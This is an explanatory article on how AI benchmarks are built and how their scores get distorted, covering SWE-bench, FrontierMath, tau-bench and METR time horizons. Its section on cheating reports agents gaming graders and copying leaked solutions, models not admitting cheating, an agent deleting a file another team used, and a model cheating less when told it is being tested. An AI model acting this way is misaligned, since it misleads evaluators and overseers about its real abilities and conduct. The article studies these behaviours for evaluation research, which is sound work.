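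When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI has since dropped the small programs from its leaderboard and changed the budget, so newer scores can't be compared with that 56%.

The models have probably seen the original code in training, because most of the programs are open source. Epoch found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they had apparently memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, although it may have helped.

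A bigger limit is that exact instructions make the task easier to do as well as to grade. The model can run the visible tests as it works, which always show roughly how much remains. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski, one of the benchmark's builders, said MirrorCode helps answer whether AI can do anything in software engineering if people tell it very precisely what to do. A firm can give such instructions if it wants to replace an old program with an identical new one, but usually not if it wants a new product, because nobody there knows yet exactly what the product should do.

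### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, which other experts have to read and check. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems instead collects unsolved problems whose solutions can be checked by a program, called a verifier. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. The solver has to fill a 668 × 668 grid with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are far too many possible grids to try them all.

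Other problems ask for a construction that works for every positive whole number, and no program can test them all. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the model submits an algorithm for these problems, and the verifier runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a search to find one. Success is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

A verifier can confirm that an answer is correct, but people still have to work out how much of it came from AI. Epoch AI expanded the benchmark to 50 problems in July 2026. In August it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic credited three people and Claude. That month it also recorded a solution to the inverse Galois problem for the group M23, which asks for a polynomial with a certain pattern of symmetries. One of the mathematicians who solved it said it would probably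 be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's, and Epoch credited the humans. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for such cases.

The benchmark gives no percentage score for each model. Once someone solves a problem, the solution is published and later models could look it up, so Epoch AI retires the problem. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could confirm. A model that left a third of them unsolved might have solved every problem with a confirmable solution.

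Verifiers can't measure importance either. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first problem AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper whose two authors had tried several times to settle it. Epoch later removed this problem because it wasn't notable enough. It removed two others because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions, which in the formula means $g$ was too high. One of these, a question about knots, had been an example of a potential breakthrough in the pilot version.

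The need for a verifier also excludes much of mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This benchmark couldn't have included that problem, arguably the most famous open one in mathematics, because a verifier could have confirmed only a counterexample, and Epoch left out problems for which mathematicians expected none to exist.

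Another Epoch benchmark can include such problems because models write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, and four other models solved none. Lean accepts almost no false proofs, so $f$ is close to zero, but a model that finds a correct proof and can't translate it into Lean gets no credit. The translation can be a huge job, and for an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. The 3% score may therefore understate how many of the problems GPT-6 Astra could solve in prose.

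The fixed list still shows how often models fail, which announcements of AI breakthroughs leave out. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, such demonstrations are not a systematic study of what AI can do.

### Which feature to give up

Both MirrorCode and Open Problems depart from the usual design of reasoning benchmarks, which uses text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours and do better than AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) declared this design obsolete. Epoch proposed that builders give up at least one of these features and thought that giving up any of them would be fruitful, though it would take more time and money.

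A benchmark that isn't limited to text can stay simple in other ways. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored about 40%, and informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. The answers are easy to grade, as they are in MirrorCode, which has long tasks, and Open Problems, which doesn't require that human experts can already do the work.

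The remaining option is to accept outputs that are hard to grade. Epoch AI suggests using settings where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human contestants' solutions. A model could similarly submit an article to a law review or enter a short-story contest.

This option seems the most valuable for predicting performance at work, because longer or harder tasks don't help measure qualities that the grader never checks. The benchmark's builders also don't have to invent a standard, since the profession already has one. But professions developed their standards for human work, and their judges take some things on trust. A journal's reviewers usually assume that an author really ran the experiments in a paper. If a model invented its data, they might accept the paper anyway,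 so the builders would have to check the data themselves.

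## How do broken tasks, leaked answers and cheating distort scores?

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later that year it audited Pro as well, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Engineers had checked the tasks in both benchmarks by hand before release.

### Three versions of SWE-bench

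The original SWE-bench of 2023 took its tasks almost unchanged from GitHub, and OpenAI found many of them unfair. Some tests rejected correct repairs, some descriptions left out things the tests checked, and some tests could fail because of how the computer was set up. In 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 of the tasks each reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of these 500 still contained errors.

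In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

The tests in 35.5% of the audited tasks required details that the task descriptions didn't specify. In one task, the solver must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. The tests in another 18.8% checked for features that the descriptions didn't mention. In one of these tasks, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

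The 59.4% applies only to hard tasks and amounts to 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, which is still well above Epoch's estimate. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the limit. OpenAI also audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could have missed tests that are too lenient. Those are found among the tasks that models pass, where METR's maintainers found so much unusable work.

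OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1, so the model was apparently drawing on release notes from its training data.

SWE-Bench Pro seemed to solve both problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 code projects, whose human solutions change 107 lines on average. People rewrote the task descriptions, listed the requirements, specified the names that the tests used, and removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. To limit contamination, the builders took the public tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences, which they expected to deter AI companies from training on the code. Of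 the rest, they kept 858 secret and based 276 on private code bought from startups. When OpenAI checked Pro for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may come from looser test conditions. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale AI's early report of the results, *SWE-Bench Pro*, but 36.3% on the company's leaderboard for runs with no cost limit.

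### Which way each flaw moves a score

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts the broken tasks in Pro into four categories. *Overly strict tests* enforce details that the description doesn't mention, and *underspecified prompts* leave out whole requirements that the tests check. Both lower scores by failing correct or reasonable work. *Misleading prompts* usually lower scores too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the audit in which the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. *Low-coverage tests* raise scores because they check too little of the requested feature and let incomplete work pass.

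Strict tests and leaked answers distort scores more together than either would alone, because they can rank a model above one that is better at programming. A model that works only from the description can solve the problem and still fail a strict test, while a model that remembers the original fix already knows the name or the second space that the test requires.

### What can 80.3% mean if 30% of the tasks are broken?

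If the best model had failed every broken task, its score could not have exceeded 70%. It must therefore have passed some of them. Let $s$ be its pass rate on sound tasks and $b$ its pass rate on broken ones:

$$0.803 = 0.7s + 0.3b$$

If the model passed every broken task, $s$ would be about 72%. If it passed every sound task, $b$ would be about 34%. The model could therefore have solved anywhere from about 72% to 100% of the sound tasks, a range too wide for a buyer to judge how often it would succeed.

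Lenient tests can't explain all of the passes on broken tasks. The model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's engineers judged 249 tasks broken, leaving 482 others. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the main fault they named was tests that checked too little. Even if the model passed all 69 of those and all 482 others, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks whose main flaw should have made them harder. A review that used AI agents found fewer broken tasks, but the same calculation still gives at least 26. The model may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, which would make those tasks unfair but not impossible. It may also have known or found the original answer.

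The rise in scores is easier to interpret than the scores themselves. About 30% of the tasks are broken, so they can account for at most about 30 of the 57 points gained, and at least about 27 must come from sound tasks. Models clearly got better at passing sound tasks, although copying may explain some of the gain. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's history instead of working it out.

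When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its index, the order of the leading systems changed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Copying can change a ranking because it raises the scores of only the models that do it.

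### Agents and engineers as reviewers

OpenAI audited Pro in two stages. An automatic filter used the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and labelled 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers agreed with the agents' category of fault in 74% of cases.

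The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half of these cases. This flaw is the hardest to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong, so a reviewer has to imagine a bad solution that would pass.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. Both percentages are therefore closer to minimums than to estimates, unless the reviewers were too harsh. If one in ten of the unflagged tasks were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to about 40%. OpenAI could have reduced this uncertainty with little extra work by having its engineers review a random sample of 50 unflagged tasks.

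Hand-checking before release isn't enough, because SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both had it and still contained faults. Stronger models expose new faults, as they did on CORE-Bench, so someone has to keep repeating the audit. Agents make repeated audits affordable, but a benchmark that relies on agents alone will probably keep too many lenient tests.

A more reliable way to find lenient tests is to submit wrong answers on purpose. *Veritas* (2026) did this with DeepSWE by deleting one block of changes from each correct solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete version still received full marks. An earlier audit by Datacurve, the company that built DeepSWE, found far less leniency. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each benchmark and had a language model judge the patches. It found that DeepSWE's graders accepted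 wrong work 0.3% of the time and Pro's 8.5%. Both findings can be right, since Datacurve judged work that models had actually submitted, and models may rarely leave out exactly the part that the tests fail to check. But Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival's, so the deliberate test is better evidence of how lenient the graders could be.

A third round of repairs has already begun. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a "SWE-Bench Pro Verified" and several automated tools for auditing benchmarks.

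### How to detect leaked answers

The most direct way to detect contamination is to test whether a model can recite the answers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests for each task in SWE-bench Verified and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. A judge model recorded how much new, task-specific information those models revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models recalled some tasks in detail. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identifier, produced the exact change and its line numbers.

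A model that reproduces a comment word for word almost certainly saw the material. Failure to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that the model didn't, because a model may have learned something useful from a text it can't recite. Recall also doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved give a rough estimate of 6.2 percentage points on a set of 500, although memory may not explain all of them and may have helped on other tasks.

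Another method compares a model's results on tasks from before and after the date when its training data ended. A sharp drop suggests that the model had seen the older tasks, but the newer ones may simply be harder. An older model, whose training ended before either group of tasks existed, can help separate the two explanations. With $a$ for the pass rates of the model under suspicion and $b$ for those of the older model, the drop that difficulty doesn't explain is

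$$(a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{new}}) - (b_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose the suspected model falls from 70% to 50% and the older one from 40% to 30%. If harder tasks lowered both scores by the same 10 points, contamination could account for the other 10 points of the suspected model's drop. That assumption is doubtful when one model is much stronger.

Training cutoff dates no longer offer a simple defence, because many models can now search the internet during a test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, points out that a model can find leaked answers this way even when the benchmark is newer than the model. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, cites a study by Han and colleagues in which some models' results on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% when they lost access to Hugging Face, a site that hosted some of the test data. The answer may also be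 in the test environment itself. Evaluators can block both routes more easily than they can remove something from a model's training. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which reports a new model's scores on Pro, describes a similar change to keep the answers out of reach.

The third method is to build a new set of tasks by the original procedure and see whether scores drop, as researchers did with ImageNet. Pro's private tasks allow a rough version of this. Scale AI reports that Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on the public tasks to 17.8% on the startups' private code, while GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. But the startups' code may be harder, and with only 276 private tasks, the difference between the two drops could be chance. The 858 secret tasks would make a better comparison because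 the builders designed them to mirror the public ones.

A fresh set of tasks is the most useful of these methods because it shows how the model scores without the leak, whereas recall shows only that a leak occurred. It is also the most expensive, and it works only while the new tasks remain secret or unused.

### Training on near copies

A developer can raise a model's score without training on any test question, by training it on similar tasks. The procedure that produced SWE-bench can turn thousands of other bug fixes into practice tasks with the same kind of description and hidden test. Deng and colleagues included models trained on such tasks in their evaluation, and they cite work showing that these tasks can be used for training as well as testing.

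Gulliksen's distinction between two kinds of coaching implies that such practice is harmless if it makes the model better at repairing software, but not if the model mainly learns what SWE-bench descriptions leave out and what the tests usually check. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training for outsiders to tell which has happened.

The methods for detecting leaks also fail here. The model can't recite answers it never saw, and it does well both on tasks from after its cutoff date and on a fresh set made by the old procedure, because they have the same form as its practice tasks. An evaluator would need to test the same ability in a different form, which DeepSWE partly does. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch and never added to the real projects, with hand-written graders that check what the program does. A model that had only learned the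 patterns of SWE-bench tasks should lose some of its advantage there, at least until developers make practice tasks in the style of DeepSWE.

### An agent that does nothing

A model can pass some tasks even without practice. *τ-bench* (2024) tests customer service by having an AI agent talk to a simulated customer while following company policy. In the airline section, some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund they aren't entitled to. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the airline's database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing can also pass.

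An agent that never answers the customer also leaves the database unchanged, which is enough to pass some tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. GPT-4o, one of the best models when the benchmark came out, scored about 35% on the airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later compared 14 models in one general harness and reported 30% for GPT-5 and 54% for Claude Opus 4.1.

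Subtracting 38 points from every score would be wrong, because real agents often fail these tasks by granting a request they should refuse. Refusing correctly is a useful skill, but the score doesn't separate it from the other skills being tested. Claude Opus 4.1's 54% could mean that it passed all of the tasks that require no change and about a quarter of the rest, or that it failed all of the tasks that require no change and passed 87% of the rest. An airline would want to know which, since the first agent usually fails when a task requires a change and the second grants refunds it should refuse.

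Running a do-nothing agent takes almost no effort, and it would have exposed the fault before release. The problem persists in the successor, τ²-bench. *Veritas* examined 146 tasks and found 24 where a do-nothing agent passes the database check. In another 33, the do-nothing agent fails but a nearly right answer passes.

### Agents that cheat

When an agent that does nothing passes a task, it does so by accident. More capable agents sometimes look for ways to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. CAISI distinguishes finding a solution that should have been out of reach from grader gaming, which means producing work that passes the automatic check but doesn't do what the evaluator wanted.

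Cheating inflates some scores much more than others. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found in 2025 that o4-mini had passed five by gaming the tests and o3 had passed two by looking up newer code. Several other models had no such passes, and the effect on any model's score was at most about one percentage point. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. The security company Dreadnode found a much larger effect in July 2026, when it tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 41.5%, which fell to 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. The strictest instruction against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit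 it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Part of the difference comes from how easy a test makes it to cheat, since public puzzles often have published solutions. But agents also try to cheat on carefully designed tests. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 very long software tasks, had people attack its tests to find weaknesses and added several layers of checks. Agents still tried to exploit the grader or the environment in 13.8% of runs.

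In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios meant to resemble ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
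|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences in this table mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model may cheat about as rarely as the OpenAI models or nearly as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance. A buyer who sees similar scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 on another benchmark should check how Flash got its passes. But the cheating rates can't be used to correct those scores, because they come from different tasks and cheating doesn't necessarily turn a failure into a pass.

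Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026) notes that human inspection and LLM judges can both be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Reiter describes a related approach by Zhong and colleagues, in which the tests contradict each other, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Both methods give clear counts, but only in situations set up to reveal cheating, and an agent may behave differently when the shortcut is less obvious.

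Models often suspect that they are being tested, and this can change how much they cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment from November 2026 that used a task with an obvious planted shortcut and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still exploited a weak grader on an ordinary programming task. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers few tasks. If the pattern holds, planted shortcuts will make the newest models look more honest than they are on real work, where nobody tells them that they are in a benchmark.

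## Can scores be stated in units that mean something outside the test?

A percentage score depends on which tasks the builders chose, even when nobody cheats and every task works. GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench would rise if the builders added fifty easy tasks, although the model would be no better. METR instead reports results as a length of human working time, called a time horizon. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

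### From human hours to a time horizon

METR starts by paying people to do the tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as √(1 × 4), or two hours long. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and put the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

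Each model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. For each model $j$, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\ln O_j(t) = a_j - b_j \log_2 t$$

Here $O_j(t)$ stands for the model's odds of completing a task that takes people $t$ minutes, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The logarithm of the odds falls by $b_j$ each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is

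$$h_{50} = 2^{a_j/b_j}$$

Take an invented model with a horizon of four hours, whose odds of success halve whenever tasks get twice as long (which makes $b$ about 0.69 and $a$ about 5.5). Its odds are 1 to 1 on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1 on a one-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the model's 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For any success rate $q$, the horizon is

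$$h_q = h_{50}\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{\ln 2/b_j}$$

If the odds fell half as fast with task length, the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes, even though the 50% horizon was still four hours.

In the original example, the 99% horizon would be about 2.4 minutes. A firm that wants to use a model's work unchecked needs something like this figure, but METR doesn't publish it. METR says that measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same.

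At its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts ended the same way every time, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. ShellBench showed a similar pattern.

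### From minutes to a working week

The table shows how fast the horizons have grown. The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
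| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

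METR has published several doubling times for the trend, and press accounts can mix them up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling time of four months to the original plot. METR gives about seven months for that plot, which covered 2019 to 2025. Four months is close to METR's later estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. Its estimate for models released since 2024 was 89 days.

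The headlines also make a broader claim than METR does. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), limits the claim in its title to abilities that matter for AI research and development, and adds that these "are getting harder to measure". The week is also less exact than the minutes in the table's first row because, according to Faisal, most human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. The January version already had this problem, since METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

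Some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, a model designs an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff grade the design. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal reports this too, but adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can meet the grading standard and still not be worth running. Readers need both facts to see the improvement without assuming that METR has started using the designs. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few judgement tasks, so the results give little idea of how fast models will improve at them.

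The trend has been useful for forecasting, though it has underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, but guessed 24 hours because recent progress had been faster. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and in March Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. The November figure of about a week is well above the January forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so we can't use it to tell whether the March guess was too high.

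### Is a longer task a harder task?

A time horizon measures ability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 26 AI systems by replacing $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible function that the data could shape:

$$\ln O_j(t) = a_j - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

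The only restriction on $f$ is that it can't fall as tasks get longer. Over most of the range it was close to a straight line, as METR assumes. But it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

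The flexible curve also better predicted success on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had held back from the fitting. Most of that gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The objection therefore applies mostly to models from the GPT-4 era. It may still matter for current models, because nobody knows whether there is a similar flat stretch, or a steep one, between task lengths of a day and a month. Few of the tasks that long have measured human completion times.

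Nguyen and Fithian also measured each model's ability without reference to human time. Once rescaled, this measure matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than the horizons from their own improved curve did. METR's chart may therefore accurately show which models are more capable, and by roughly how much, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

Outside software, human time may predict AI success poorly. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between the two across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and METR also found a weak link for questions about videos. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, calls the horizons "benchmark-specific" because they depend on the kind of task and on whose times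 are used. METR agrees that a horizon measured on software doesn't apply to other fields. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### How far off could the hours be?

METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, although the estimate often comes from a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post from late November, redid the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the intervals around the time horizons by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR also discards failed human attempts. Taking these into account raised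 the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who give up on a task would have needed longer than those who finish it.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is partly because if every human time is too short by the same factor $c$, every horizon is too short by $c$ as well, and dividing a later horizon by an earlier one cancels $c$. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. This could happen if, as ErnestScribbler suggests, METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. Their times would make the longest tasks look too short and growth look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

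The choice of tasks affects the trend more than errors in estimating how long tasks take humans. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 for Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this mainly to new tasks that probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A time horizon therefore depends less on the choice of tasks than a percentage score does, but it still depends on it.

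The error margins are widest when there are too few tasks that the models fail. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so it needs results from tasks both shorter and longer than that. It had few tasks long enough for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. METR's interval for the model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At METR's recent doubling times, models take 11 to 16 months to improve by that factor, so the estimate could be off by many months of progress in either direction.

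Comparisons between models are more reliable than these intervals suggest. The intervals show how far an estimate might move if METR replaced its tasks with a new set. Two models that attempted the same tasks share much of that error, so Opus 4.6 may well be ahead of Opus 4.5 even though their intervals overlap. But neither estimate is precise enough for planning a day's work.

### Whose hours are they?

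The people who set METR's task times are new to each task. An employee already knows the code, the customers and what the team tried last year, so they finish the same job faster. METR therefore says its times are probably too long for an expert at work, and recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. If an experienced employee were three times faster, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to four hours of that employee's work. The developers in METR's first trial of AI tools knew their projects well, so a horizon measured on newcomers would have been a poor guide to how much AI could help them.

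The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR scores them on 16 features that make work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they average 3.2, with none above 8. METR accepts this criticism, and its own results support it. It found in its original paper that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks, and later found that their success rate dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

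Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. The 80% horizon on this work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam estimates that METR's method would give the same models horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Those ratios are shaky because Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models, so the long horizons are extrapolated from their scores on Epoch's capability index. Some of the tasks that employees assign may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. Employees also know their own work, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes may take a stranger an hour or more. But for this familiarity to explain the whole gap, the researcher would have to be 33 times faster than a stranger, which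 is hard to believe. According to Faisal, OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks its staff assign than on those in METR's original set. The gap is probably real and large, though the factor of 33 is unreliable.

The unit may also stop making sense as horizons grow. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one 1,000-hour task. Cotra points out that longer projects are usually easier to split. A team can divide up a month of building an online shop, for example, but not an hour of debugging. If a year-long project is a bundle of tasks that each take a few weeks, agents with an 80-hour horizon might complete it by dividing up the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two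 months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed instead measuring the calendar time that a large team would need.

### Hours, preferences, dollars and index points

People can picture two hours of work, which makes the time horizon easy to misread. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can run on its own for two hours. It also doesn't mean that a model can do anything a person could do in that time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart while suggesting, or stating outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

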